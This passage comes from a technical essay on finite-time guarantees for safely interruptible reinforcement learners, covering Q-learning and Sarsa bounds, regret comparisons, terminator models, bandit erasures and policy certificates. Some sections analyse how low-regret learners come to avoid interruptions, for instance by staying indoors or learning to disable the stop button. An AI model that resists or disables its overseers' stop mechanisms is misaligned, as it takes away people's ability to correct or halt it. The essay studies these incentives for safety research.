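With several learners, the probabilities of exploring and of escaping an override must shrink more slowly, because trying a particular combination of actions may require all the learners to do both at the same moment. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the square roots with $k$-th roots for $k$ agents, and call the resulting convergence "really slow". But the printed formula seems to make the probabilities shrink too fast. For a single agent it gives $\varepsilon=c/n$ and $\theta=1-c'/n$, so the product $\varepsilon(1-\theta)$ falls as $1/n^2$ and has a finite sum. With a $2k$-th root, the probability that all $k$ agents escape and explore together would be on the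 order of $1/n$, and the formula for one agent would match Orseau and Armstrong's schedule.

### A limit that applies to every learner

The delays described so far come from particular schedules and from $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. Better exploration might shorten them, but there is a limit to how much it can help.

A robot could be in either of two warehouses that differ only in the reward for driving on at the dock, which is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Stopping there earns 0 in both. The button is down at the dock, and the override always stops the robot. The robot doesn't know which warehouse it is in and has to work out whether to drive on.

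On each visit to the dock, the robot drives with probability at most $1-\theta$, whatever its base policy. With probability at least $\theta^n$, it therefore hasn't driven once in $n$ visits. In that case its data are the same in both warehouses, so any policy it settles on is wrong in one of them. The probabilities of failure in the two warehouses must add up to at least $\theta^n$. If neither is to exceed $\delta$, then $2\delta\ge\theta^n$, which means

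$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/2\delta)}{\ln(1/\theta)} .$$

For $\delta=0.05$, the robot needs at least 22 visits at $\theta=0.9$, about 230 at $\theta=0.99$ and about 2,300 at $\theta=0.999$. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the number grows in proportion to $1/(1-\theta)$. Any finite-sample bound that covers interrupted learners must therefore depend on $\theta$.

The numbers are small because one drive is enough to tell the warehouses apart. If the rewards were so noisy that the robot needed 100 drives to do so, it would need on average at least 1,000 visits at $\theta=0.9$ and 10,000 at $\theta=0.99$. If the difference lay in a room beyond three guarded cells, as in the corridor, the minimum at $\theta=0.9$ would rise from 22 visits to about 2,300 attempts at crossing.

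No starting value avoids this limit, because a value that leads to the right choice in one warehouse leads to the wrong one in the other.

When $\theta$ changes from visit to visit, the product of its values replaces $\theta^n$. If $\theta=1-1/(n+1)^2$ on the $n$-th visit, the product $\tfrac34\times\tfrac89\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\cdots$ never falls below one half. So the robot fails at least a quarter of the time in one of the two warehouses, however long it trains and whatever algorithm it uses.

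### Learning rates and the time to see everything

The argument gives a minimum. Guaranteeing success after a stated number of steps requires an upper bound on the error, which many papers study for Q-learning without interruptions. The algorithm is called asynchronous when the data come from one continuous run and each step updates one entry of the table. The usual aim is to bring every entry within some distance $\xi$ of its true value in $Q^*$, with high probability.

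*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that the time to convergence can grow exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a learning rate of $1/n$, but grows only polynomially with a rate of $1/n^\omega$, where $\omega$ lies between one half and 1.

A state with a single action that gives no reward and leads back to the same state shows why. Its true value is 0. If its estimate starts at some other number, each update multiplies the estimate by $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$. With $\alpha=1/n$, about $1/n^{1-\gamma}$ of the initial error is left after $n$ visits. For $\gamma=0.9$, cutting the error to a tenth takes about five billion visits. With $\alpha=1/n^{0.8}$, it takes about 4,900. An override that holds a robot in place creates much the same loop if "stop" has the highest estimate there.

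Both rates satisfy the conditions of the safe interruptibility theorems, so the theorems give a designer no reason to prefer one to the other. But a designer who cares about finite training should avoid $1/n$.

Even-Dar and Mansour state their bounds in terms of the cover time, roughly the number of steps a run needs to visit every state-action pair at least once. Interruptions can lengthen the cover time a great deal. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, list the earlier bounds next to their own, which makes it easy to see what a tenfold longer cover time would do when $\gamma=0.9$:

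| Bound | Power of the cover time | Effect of a tenfold longer cover time |
|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and Mansour, rate $1/n$ | 10 | 10 billion times as many steps |
| Even-Dar and Mansour, best $1/n^\omega$ | About 4.3 | About 20,000 times |
| Li and colleagues, constant rate | 1 | 10 times |

These are upper bounds, so some of the improvement comes from better proofs and not from faster learning.

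### Bounds for a constant interruption probability

The main result of Li and colleagues replaces the cover time with two other quantities. The first, $\mu_{\min}$, is the long-run share of steps that goes to the rarest state-action pair. The second is the mixing time $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$, the number of steps after which the agent's whereabouts hardly depend on where it started. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps that suffices is

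$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\,\xi^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)} .$$

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, reduce the fifth power to a fourth. They also show that Q-learning can't do better than the fourth power in general, even when every update draws fresh samples for all pairs. Their proof uses an environment with four states, one of which offers two identical actions. Taking the maximum of the two actions' estimates makes that state's value too high. The overestimation in van Hasselt's roulette example is therefore a proven limitation of Q-learning that extends beyond roulette. A variant with less noisy updates reduces the fourth power to a third but keeps the factor $1/\mu_{\min}$. The bound for ordinary asynchronous Q-learning in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes that factor.

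These theorems assume that one fixed policy collects all the data. An interruptible policy qualifies if $\theta$ is constant and the base policy doesn't change. For instance, the base policy could choose actions at random throughout training, and the designer could read the greedy policy from the table at the end. The influence of the starting point must also fade over time, which rules out rooms that the robot can't leave.

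Now take a guarded state $s$ and an action $a$ that the override never picks. The pair's share of steps is

$$\mu(s,a)=\mu(s)\,(1-\theta)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

If this is the rarest pair and the state's share $\mu(s)$ doesn't change, the upper bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\theta)$, as does the lower bound from the two-warehouse example. The upper bound is 10 times larger at $\theta=0.9$ than without interruptions, and 100 times larger at $\theta=0.99$.

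When the robot must pass several guarded states in a row, $\mu(s)$ shrinks as well. With three guarded states, the factor becomes $1/(1-\theta)^3$, or 1,000 at $\theta=0.9$. The mixing time may also change. If the override holds the robot in place, the robot stays there for about $1/(1-\theta)$ steps each time, so its position depends on its starting point for longer. An override that returns the robot to the start has the opposite effect.

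The bounds are more useful for this kind of scaling than for planning a run. Suppose a warehouse has ten states and four actions, and a random base policy visits all 40 pairs equally often. One state is guarded with $\theta=0.9$, so each action blocked there is taken about once in 400 steps instead of once in 40. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=1$, the main term of the 2021 bound rises from 400,000 steps to 4 million. But at 95% confidence, its logarithmic factors multiply these figures by tens of millions, and the constant in front has no stated value.

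The two-state environment allows a direct comparison. Freeze the base policy of the stuck learner, which prefers $b$ in both states and explores 10% of the time. At $\theta=0.9$ the pair of $s_2$ and $a$ gets one step in 4,200. This is the same wait as the 4,000 visits to $s_1$ calculated earlier, now with the steps in $s_2$ included. To be sure of ranking the actions in $s_1$ correctly, whose true values differ by 0.1, the learner needs every entry to be within 0.05. The main term of the bound then comes to

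$$4{,}200\times\frac{1}{0.5^4}\times\frac{1}{0.05^2}\approx27\text{ million}$$

steps before the logarithmic factors. By direct calculation, three samples of $a$ are enough at a learning rate of 0.5, which takes about 13,000 steps. The bound is so much larger because it has to cover environments with random outcomes, and this one has none.

### Why these bounds fail as θ approaches 1

In the safe interruptibility theorems, $\theta$ rises over time, which pushes the blocked pair's share, and therefore $\mu_{\min}$, towards zero. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that the general bound becomes vacuous if a policy rules out even one action, because $\mu_{\min}$ is then 0. The override rules out an action when $\theta=1$.

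Substituting the current value of $\theta$ into the formula doesn't work either. The proofs rely on fixed long-run shares, which a policy that keeps changing doesn't have. If $\theta$ were 0.9 for most of a run and 0.999 only at the end, the final value would make the data look far worse than they are, and the starting value would make them look better.

A designer can get round this by raising $\theta$ in stages. Suppose the base policy chooses at random, $\theta$ is constant within each stage, and $1-\theta$ halves from one stage to the next. Each stage meets the conditions of the 2021 theorem, which holds for any starting table whose entries lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. To guarantee the same accuracy at the end of each stage, each stage must be about twice as long as the one before. So $1-\theta$ falls roughly as $1/t$, as fast as the earlier calculation allows. With three guarded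 cells in a row, each stage must be eight times as long as the one before, and $1-\theta$ can fall only as $1/t^{1/3}$.

This staircase is again derived from the theorem and is not a published result. It also lacks a base policy that improves during training, which the safe interruptibility theorems provide. The robot acts at random whenever it is free to, until the designer replaces its policy.

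### Policies that change during training

A normal learner's base policy changes at almost every step, and the data it collects change too. Most finite-sample bounds for Q-learning don't cover this case, although nearly everyone who uses the algorithm trains this way.

Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, prove a bound for such a learner. The learner picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise uses a softmax rule, which favours actions with higher estimates but can still pick any action. The theorem requires only that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, which is true in any communicating environment. Nanda and Chen show that Q-learning can fail without this condition.

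Their bound depends on the floor $\lambda=\varepsilon/m$, below which no action's probability can fall, and on a number $r$, which is at least the number of moves between the two states furthest apart. For small $\xi$, the number of steps that suffices grows as

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^{4r+2}\,\xi^2}.$$

The accuracy $\xi$ enters in the same way as for a fixed policy, but the price of weak exploration is much higher.

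As stated, this bound does not cover an interrupted learner, because its formula for the policy has no term for an override. For a constant $\theta$, though, extending it seems to require only a small change. The proof needs a minimum probability for every action and a policy that changes smoothly as the table changes. Mixing in a fixed interruption policy preserves the smoothness and lowers the minimum probability to $(1-\theta)\varepsilon/m$. If the rest of the proof still holds, interruptions multiply the bound by $1/(1-\theta)^{4r+2}$.

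If we add a way back from the far room to the corridor, $r$ is at least 4, so the factor at $\theta=0.9$ is at least $10^{18}$. But the override makes a crossing only 1,000 times rarer for a robot that wants to cross. Much of the difference arises because the proof treats every state as guarded and every action as one that only exploration could produce. Part of this pessimism is justified, because the corridor's feedback loop leads the robot to prefer "return".

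A rising $\theta$ is harder to handle. Nanda and Chen derive their theorem from an inequality for a single update, which allows $\varepsilon$ to vary over time and could presumably allow $\theta$ to vary too. Each update shrinks the bound on the error by a fraction that, in the corridor, contains $\lambda$ to at least the fourth power. On the square-root schedule the floor falls as $1/n$, so these fractions have a finite sum and the bound levels off above zero. The learner still converges, as Orseau and Armstrong proved, but this method doesn't bound how long that takes.

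On the logarithmic schedule, the fractions shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, provided the learning rate doesn't fall too fast. A finite-time bound along these lines looks possible, but it would be of little practical use. With four actions, $r=4$ and the floor at its value after a million steps, the factor $1/\lambda^{4r+2}$ is about $10^{52}$.

Another obstacle is that Orseau and Armstrong's schedules are for an $\varepsilon$-greedy base policy, which switches abruptly when two estimates swap order. Nanda and Chen's proof doesn't cover this policy even without an override, and as far as they know, no one had analysed Q-learning with it in finite time. So none of the bounds discussed here covers the learner in the safe interruptibility theorem, which has an $\varepsilon$-greedy base policy and a rising $\theta$.

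One part of their analysis does carry over unchanged, because it doesn't depend on how the learner collected its data. If every entry of a Q-table is within $\xi$ of $Q^*$, the policy that is greedy in that table has action values within

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\xi$$

of the optimal ones. For $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 18. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 from this source, each entry has to be accurate to about 0.056, which takes over 300 times as much data as an accuracy of 1. If the base policy still explores, it can lose up to a further $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$ that is 2, so a designer who wants a useful guarantee should switch off exploration before deployment.

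### Sarsa

Even without interruptions, finite-time analyses of Sarsa don't guarantee the convergence to $Q^*$ that safe interruptibility needs. According to Nanda and Chen, these analyses assume that the policy responds only weakly to changes in the Q-values. But for Sarsa to reach $Q^*$, its policy has to come arbitrarily close to greedy, and when two actions have similar estimates, a small change in the Q-values can greatly change a nearly greedy policy.

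Safe Sarsa converges to $Q^*$ if its exploration fades to zero, but a bound for ordinary Sarsa assumes that the agent carries out the next action used in the update. With constant exploration, Safe Sarsa would instead approach the values of a policy that keeps exploring, which are generally lower than $Q^*$.

Under interruptions, ordinary Sarsa approaches the wrong values, so even a perfect finite-sample bound would show only how soon it gets close to them. In the two-state environment at $\theta=0.9$, for example, its value for going to $s_2$ approaches 1.5 instead of 2.

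## Does any regret bound cover safe interruptibility?

A bound on Q-table error is one way to describe finite training, and a bound on regret is another. Regret is the total amount by which a learner falls short of a comparison policy over a stated number of steps. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average shortfall per step shrinks to zero. For an interrupted learner, the comparison policy determines which behaviour has low regret.

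### Three comparisons

In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state environment with $\theta=0.9$, always taking $a$ earns 0.55 per step, compared with 1 without interruptions, while staying in $s_1$ earns 0.9. The table shows the regret of both base policies over 1,000 steps.

| Base policy | Reward lost against the uninterrupted optimum | Reward lost against the best interruptible policy | Base-policy regret |
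|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $a$ | 450 | 350 | 0 |
| Stay in $s_1$ | 100 | 0 | 200 |

The first comparison is with an agent that nobody interrupts. Both policies earn a fixed amount less reward per step than this agent, so their regret grows linearly, and learning cannot prevent this. Obeying the button reduces reward, so only an agent that ignored it could bring this regret to zero.

The second comparison is with the best policy that still obeys the button. This lowers the regret in both rows by 100, so the policies rank in the same order. The agent that steers around interruptions has no regret, while the one with the optimal base policy has a regret of 350. An algorithm guaranteed to have low regret of this kind will therefore learn the behaviour that safe interruptibility is meant to prevent.

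The third comparison leaves out the reward collected during training. It adds up the gaps $\Delta_t$ from the definition of safe interruptibility, and the total is the base-policy regret,

$$B_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t .$$

The weak form of safe interruptibility requires exactly that $B_T$ grow more slowly than $T$. Orseau and Armstrong's definition is therefore already a condition on regret, but it specifies no rate. Regret of $\sqrt T$ satisfies it, and so does regret of $T/\log\log T$.

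If it came with a rate, the measure would describe a transient bias well. The Q-learner that got stuck in $s_1$ had a gap of 0.2 for about 4,500 visits, so it accumulated a base-policy regret of about 900 there, not counting exploration. A learner in the same position without interruptions would have accumulated about 100.

Exploration adds to base-policy regret, because the base policy includes exploratory actions. Once the greedy policy in the two-state environment is right, random actions add about $0.55\,\varepsilon$ of regret per step on average. Over a million steps, the total is about 1,600 on the schedule $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ and about 43,000 on the schedule $\varepsilon=1/\log t$. On the second schedule, exploration alone makes base-policy regret grow as $T/\log T$. A designer who plans to deploy the greedy policy can exclude the regret from exploration by measuring the greedy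 policy instead.

Base-policy regret also judges an agent only from the states it has reached, a kind of comparison that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. If an action leads to a state where every choice earns the same low reward forever, as when a robot rolls off the dock and breaks, the agent has no regret from then on. The measure therefore suits environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes, as the theorems for Q-learning assume.

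### Learning what makes people stop the agent

The nearest published bound is in a paper by Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*. Their agent works in episodes of at most $H$ steps, under an observer who can end an episode early. A passenger in a self-driving car might do this after too many uncomfortable manoeuvres. Each action in each state adds a hidden cost $c$, and the observer ends the episode at step $h$ with probability

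$$\rho\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{h}c_t(s_t,a_t)-b\Bigr),\qquad \rho(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The constant $b$ sets how much cost the observer tolerates. With $b=6$, an agent that has incurred no costs faces a 0.25% chance of being stopped at each step. The chance rises to 4.7% after costs of 3 and to 50% after costs of 6. A stopped agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

If the agent knew the costs, it could act optimally by keeping track of its state and the total cost so far. It doesn't know them, so it estimates them from the pattern of stops. For any guess at the costs, the model gives a probability for every step the agent survived and every stop it suffered. The estimator picks the costs that maximise

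$$\sum_{\text{steps survived}}\log(1-\rho)+\sum_{\text{stops}}\log\rho\;-\;\lambda\lVert c\rVert^2 ,$$

where the last term keeps the estimates from becoming too large. Surviving a step is evidence too, so the agent learns about costs even in episodes that nobody cuts short. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error for each state-action pair shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits.

Their algorithm, TermCRL, plans optimistically. Before each episode it raises the estimated rewards and lowers the estimated costs, by more for pairs it has rarely tried, and finds the best policy for this flattering picture. It then runs the policy for one episode and updates the estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order

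$$\sqrt{\kappa\,S^2A^2H^{8.5}L^3K\,\log^3(SAHK/\delta)} .$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $L$ limits the overall size of the costs. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some histories make a stop very unlikely or nearly certain, because one more bad action then hardly changes the probability of a stop. With $b=6$ and no costs so far, $\kappa$ is already about 400.

The average regret per episode falls as $1/\sqrt K$, the usual rate for learners without a terminator, but the other factors make the bound useless for planning a run. In an example with ten states, four actions, 20 steps per episode and $b$ still 6, one state-action pair costs 0.3 each time and the rest cost nothing. Even without the constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about $4\times10^{14}$ episodes.

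### Tests on driving and arcade games

For larger problems, Tennenholtz and colleagues built TermPG, which adds the same ideas to a policy-gradient method. Three neural networks estimate the costs, and the policy receives their lowest estimate of the recent total cost as an extra input. The method also multiplies future reward by the estimated chance that the agent won't be stopped before collecting it. This deliberately lowers the effective discount factor, which the operator's stops described earlier did by accident.

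In their driving game, the agent earns reward for overtaking on a five-lane road. The first test stopped the agent for collecting coins, and it could learn to avoid them only from the stops. For the second, five people labelled recorded drives by ending them when they felt "continual discomfort". A model trained on the resulting 512 terminations then simulated the passenger. The other tests used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with invented costs for behaviour such as keeping the paddle in certain areas in Breakout.

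| Test | Best standard policy-gradient variant | TermPG | Best version of TermPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.9 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Driving, human terminations | 7.4 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Space Invaders | 7.6 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Asterix | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The scores are average rewards, excluding penalties added for training. The standard variants include one with a memory and one that loses a fixed amount when stopped. TermPG did better than all of them in every test. In the coin test, its average and the best competitor's differ by about half, which doesn't match the paper's claim that TermPG doubled the competitor's reward. Removing the survival discount lowered the score in all six tests. Giving the learner half or twice the true length of the passenger's memory mostly did little harm.

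The terminator was active throughout, so the scores don't show what the policies would do without it.

The regret bound has the same limitation, because it compares the learner with the policy that earns the most *given* the terminations, the second comparison above. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, since an agent that survives longer collects more. That is reasonable when people stop the agent because they want it to drive differently. But if people stop a robot only to carry it in from the rain, the same algorithm learns that going outside leads to less reward and keeps the robot indoors.

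The agent could also learn to disable the button. The model allows negative costs, which are meant to represent good behaviour that makes the observer more patient. Disabling the button would also make a stop less likely, so the estimator would assign that action a large negative cost, and the planner would choose it whenever the gain was worth the extra steps.

TermCRL estimates the task and the observer separately, so a designer could plan with the termination probability set to zero and obtain a policy that ignores the observer. But the regret bound wouldn't cover that policy. TermCRL explores a state only if visiting it looks worthwhile despite the risk of termination, so it may have little data on states that lie beyond a likely termination.

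*Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, a follow-up by Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), models something closer to an override. The environment switches among $M+1$ contexts, with probabilities that depend on the agent's history, and each context has its own rewards and transitions. A context can represent a person taking control for a short time, and termination is a special case. Regret is at most of order $\sqrt{H^6M^{4.5}S^2A^2L^2\kappa K}$ up to logarithms, and an easier-to-compute version has a somewhat larger bound. But the comparison policy again takes the person's reactions into account, so an agent with low regret will try to bring about the contexts that give it more reward.

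### Emergency stops, lost commands and mentors

An emergency stop can speed up learning by keeping the agent out of irrelevant states. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) end the episode with no further reward whenever the agent leaves a chosen set of states. If an expert policy visits each excluded state $s$ with probability $h(s)$ per episode, and an episode can earn at most $H$, the best policy under the stops loses at most $H\sum h(s)$ per episode compared with the expert. For example, if the probabilities add up to 1% and $H$ is 100, the loss is at most 1. The learner's regret relative to that best policy depends only on the remaining states. In a slippery grid world, excluding half the states made Q-learning much faster with little loss in final performance. However, the bound allows the loss in every episode, so it grows linearly with the number of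 episodes unless the expert never visits the excluded states. The agent also learns to avoid the stops, as intended. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest continuing training in the full environment afterwards, but their bound doesn't cover that phase.

Another group of results concerns bandits, which are tasks with a single state and $K$ actions, called arms. In Hanna, Karakas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures*, the learner sends its choice to a remote device, and the message gets lost with probability $q$. The device then repeats the last action it received. The best achievable regret over $T$ rounds is, up to logarithms, of order

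$$\sqrt{KT}+\frac{K}{1-q} .$$

With ten arms, a million rounds and $q=0.99$, the two terms are about 3,200 and 1,000, so even a very unreliable connection adds little regret. This is because once the learner settles on the best arm, the device keeps playing it, whether or not the messages arrive. A stop button doesn't let the best action continue. Hanna and colleagues point out that if the device played a fixed action after each lost message, regret would be linear even though the learner could still identify the best arm. If the fixed action is 0.1 worse per round, the loss in the same example is 99,000. *Multi-Agent Bandit Learning through Heterogeneous Action Erasure Channels* (2023) studies several devices whose connections fail at different rates.

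An interrupted agent, unlike Hanna's learner, usually knows which action it carried out, but this doesn't help much. *Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner see whether each message arrived and proves that the regret still can't be of a lower order. In the worst case, one arm gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Finding that arm takes on the order of $K/(1-q)$ rounds, because the learner needs that many attempts to try enough arms. Knowing which messages were lost allows a simpler algorithm, which repeats each message until it arrives and doesn't require knowledge of $q$.

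An attacker who secretly swaps actions does far more damage. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) shows that an attacker can make a standard bandit algorithm choose a target arm in all but about $\log T$ of $T$ rounds, with only about $\log T$ swaps. Whenever the learner chooses another arm, the attacker substitutes the one that looks worst. The learner attributes the poor result to the arm it chose and soon stops choosing it. The attack fails if the target is the worst arm. The paper's defence has regret of order $\max\{\log T, A\}$, where $A$ is a known limit on the number of swaps. If an override acts on a fixed share of rounds, $A$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound becomes linear. The defence is also designed for a learner that can't see the swaps, a problem that an interrupted learner can avoid by recording the executed action.

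In the last group of results, the agent decides when a person should step in. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that sometimes hands a decision to an advisor, in environments where a mistake may be permanent. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent's average regret vanishes as it gives more weight to the distant future, provided that the advisor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The analysis assumes finite numbers of states, actions and candidate environments. The algorithm must also know in advance how far ahead to plan, so its guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that may be stopped at any time.

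Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, assuming that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an early catastrophe counts in full. Both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$. But for states described by $n$ numbers, the regret can grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Cutting the average regret per step to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps for $n=1$, and $10^{22}$ times as many for $n=10$. In both papers the agent asks for help and learns from the answer. Neither bound covers a person who steps in uninvited, more and more reliably, with an action that may teach the agent nothing.

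### Turning an ordinary bound into one for interrupted learners

Literature searches found no published bound on base-policy regret under interruptions. One may still exist, perhaps in different terms, since researchers describe similar events as terminations, erasures and takeovers. For some tasks, a short unpublished argument gives such a bound by extending Karakas and colleagues' idea of repeating a request until it gets through.

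Suppose the agent works in episodes, changes its base policy only between them, and takes at most $g$ steps per episode in guarded states, where the button is down. The argument needs episodes with the same distribution as if the agent were never interrupted. Deleting the interrupted episodes would overrepresent those that avoid guarded states, because an episode with $j$ guarded steps escapes interruption with probability $(1-\theta)^j$.

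The agent can correct this by throwing away some good episodes too. It keeps an uninterrupted episode with $j$ guarded steps only with probability $(1-\theta)^{g-j}$. Every possible episode then has the same chance of being kept,

$$p=(1-\theta)^{j}(1-\theta)^{g-j}=(1-\theta)^g .$$

The agent can do this because $\theta$ is part of its own program. It learns only from the kept episodes and holds its base policy fixed between them.

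To the learning algorithm, this is ordinary training without interruptions, so an ordinary regret bound applies to the kept episodes. The others use the same base policies, each for $1/p$ episodes on average. If the ordinary regret after $N$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt N$, the expected base-policy regret over $K$ episodes is therefore at most

$$\frac1p\,C\sqrt{pK}=C\sqrt{K/p} .$$

With three guarded steps and $\theta=0.9$, $p$ is 0.001, so the learner needs 1,000 times as many episodes to reach the same average gap. This matches the earlier estimate for three guarded cells. Ainsworth and colleagues quote an ordinary regret bound of $\sqrt{HSAT}+H^2S^2A$, where $T$ counts steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for ten states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, this bound guarantees an average gap of 1 after about 220,000 episodes without interruptions. With interruptions, it takes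 about 220 million.

The argument also works if $\theta$ rises between episodes. If $1-\theta$ falls as $1/k^{\beta}$ in the $k$-th episode, base-policy regret grows at most as

$$K^{(1+g\beta)/2},$$

as long as $g\beta$ is less than 1. With one guarded step per episode and $\theta=1-1/\sqrt k$, that is $K^{3/4}$. With three guarded steps, $1-\theta$ has to fall more slowly than $1/k^{1/3}$, about the same limit as for raising $\theta$ in stages. Here, though, the base policy improves during training instead of choosing at random throughout.

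This gives the weak grade a rate, but the ordinary bounds apply only to algorithms that explore optimistically, so they don't cover ε-greedy Q-learning. The environment also has to restart after each episode, and the bound measures the gap only at those restarts, while the original definition also counts the states an override leads to. The method is wasteful too, discarding 999 out of 1,000 episodes in the example. A practical learner would use the uninterrupted parts of the discarded episodes, but a proof for that learner would have to deal with the selection bias that discarding them avoids.

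### Guarantees for an agent that may be stopped at any time

Low regret means that the learner does well on average, which doesn't guarantee that its policy is good when training stops. A more useful measure here is $N_\xi$, the number of episodes in which the base policy's gap exceeds $\xi$. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound limits this number with high probability, but only for one value of $\xi$ chosen in advance, so the learner may keep a gap just below $\xi$ forever.

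Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) removed this weakness in *Unifying PAC and Regret* with a Uniform-PAC guarantee, which limits $N_\xi$ for every $\xi$ at once, so the learner has to keep improving. The strong grade of safe interruptibility is closely related, because if $\Delta_t$ goes to zero, it exceeds any given $\xi$ only finitely often. Applied to the base policy, a Uniform-PAC bound would limit how many times this happens, just as a regret bound would give a rate for the weak grade.

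Suppose such a bound has the form $N_\xi\le1{,}000/\xi^2$. The gap then exceeds 0.1 in at most 100,000 episodes. If an operator stops training at a random point in the first million, the chance of being left with a gap above 0.1 is at most 10%. But the bound doesn't limit when these episodes occur, so this reasoning fails for an operator who decides when to stop by watching the agent.

The usual proofs of such bounds rely on optimism. If an optimistic policy is far from optimal, it must lead to state-action pairs that the learner has misjudged. Running the policy produces data on those pairs, which helps to correct the learner's estimates and so limits the number of mistakes. When an override replaces an unfamiliar action chosen by the base policy with a different one, the learner gets no data on the unfamiliar action, so with $\theta=1$ it can repeat the same mistake forever.

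With a constant $\theta$ below 1, discarding episodes as above restores the link. Each bad policy lasts $1/p$ episodes on average instead of one, so the limit on the expected number of bad episodes grows by a factor of $1/p$. In the example with $p=0.001$, the limit rises from 100,000 to 100 million. If $\theta$ rises towards 1, the later a bad policy appears, the longer it can last. The share of bad episodes still goes to zero when $g\beta<1$, but the argument no longer gives a fixed limit on the number of bad episodes, so the Uniform-PAC guarantee is lost.

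An operator deciding whether to stop now needs a guarantee about the current policy. Policy certificates, which Dann and colleagues introduced in 2019, provide one. Before each episode, the algorithm outputs an upper bound on the current policy's gap that holds with high probability. It can compute this bound by subtracting the lowest plausible value of the current policy from the highest plausible value of the best policy.

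Arguments based on certificates carry over to interrupted training better than arguments that count mistakes. The plausible ranges depend only on how the environment responded to the actions the agent carried out, so they remain valid whoever chose those actions. The algorithm must evaluate the base policy without its override and record the executed actions. Blocked actions then keep wide ranges, and the certificate stays large for as long as the missing data could matter.

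In the two warehouses that differ only in the reward for driving on at the dock, a robot that has never driven on there can't rule out that stopping loses 1, or that driving does. If the base policy firmly chooses either action, the robot's certificate for that decision therefore can't fall below 1. With $\theta=0.99$, the robot has still never driven on there after 100 visits in 37% of runs, even if it tries to every time.
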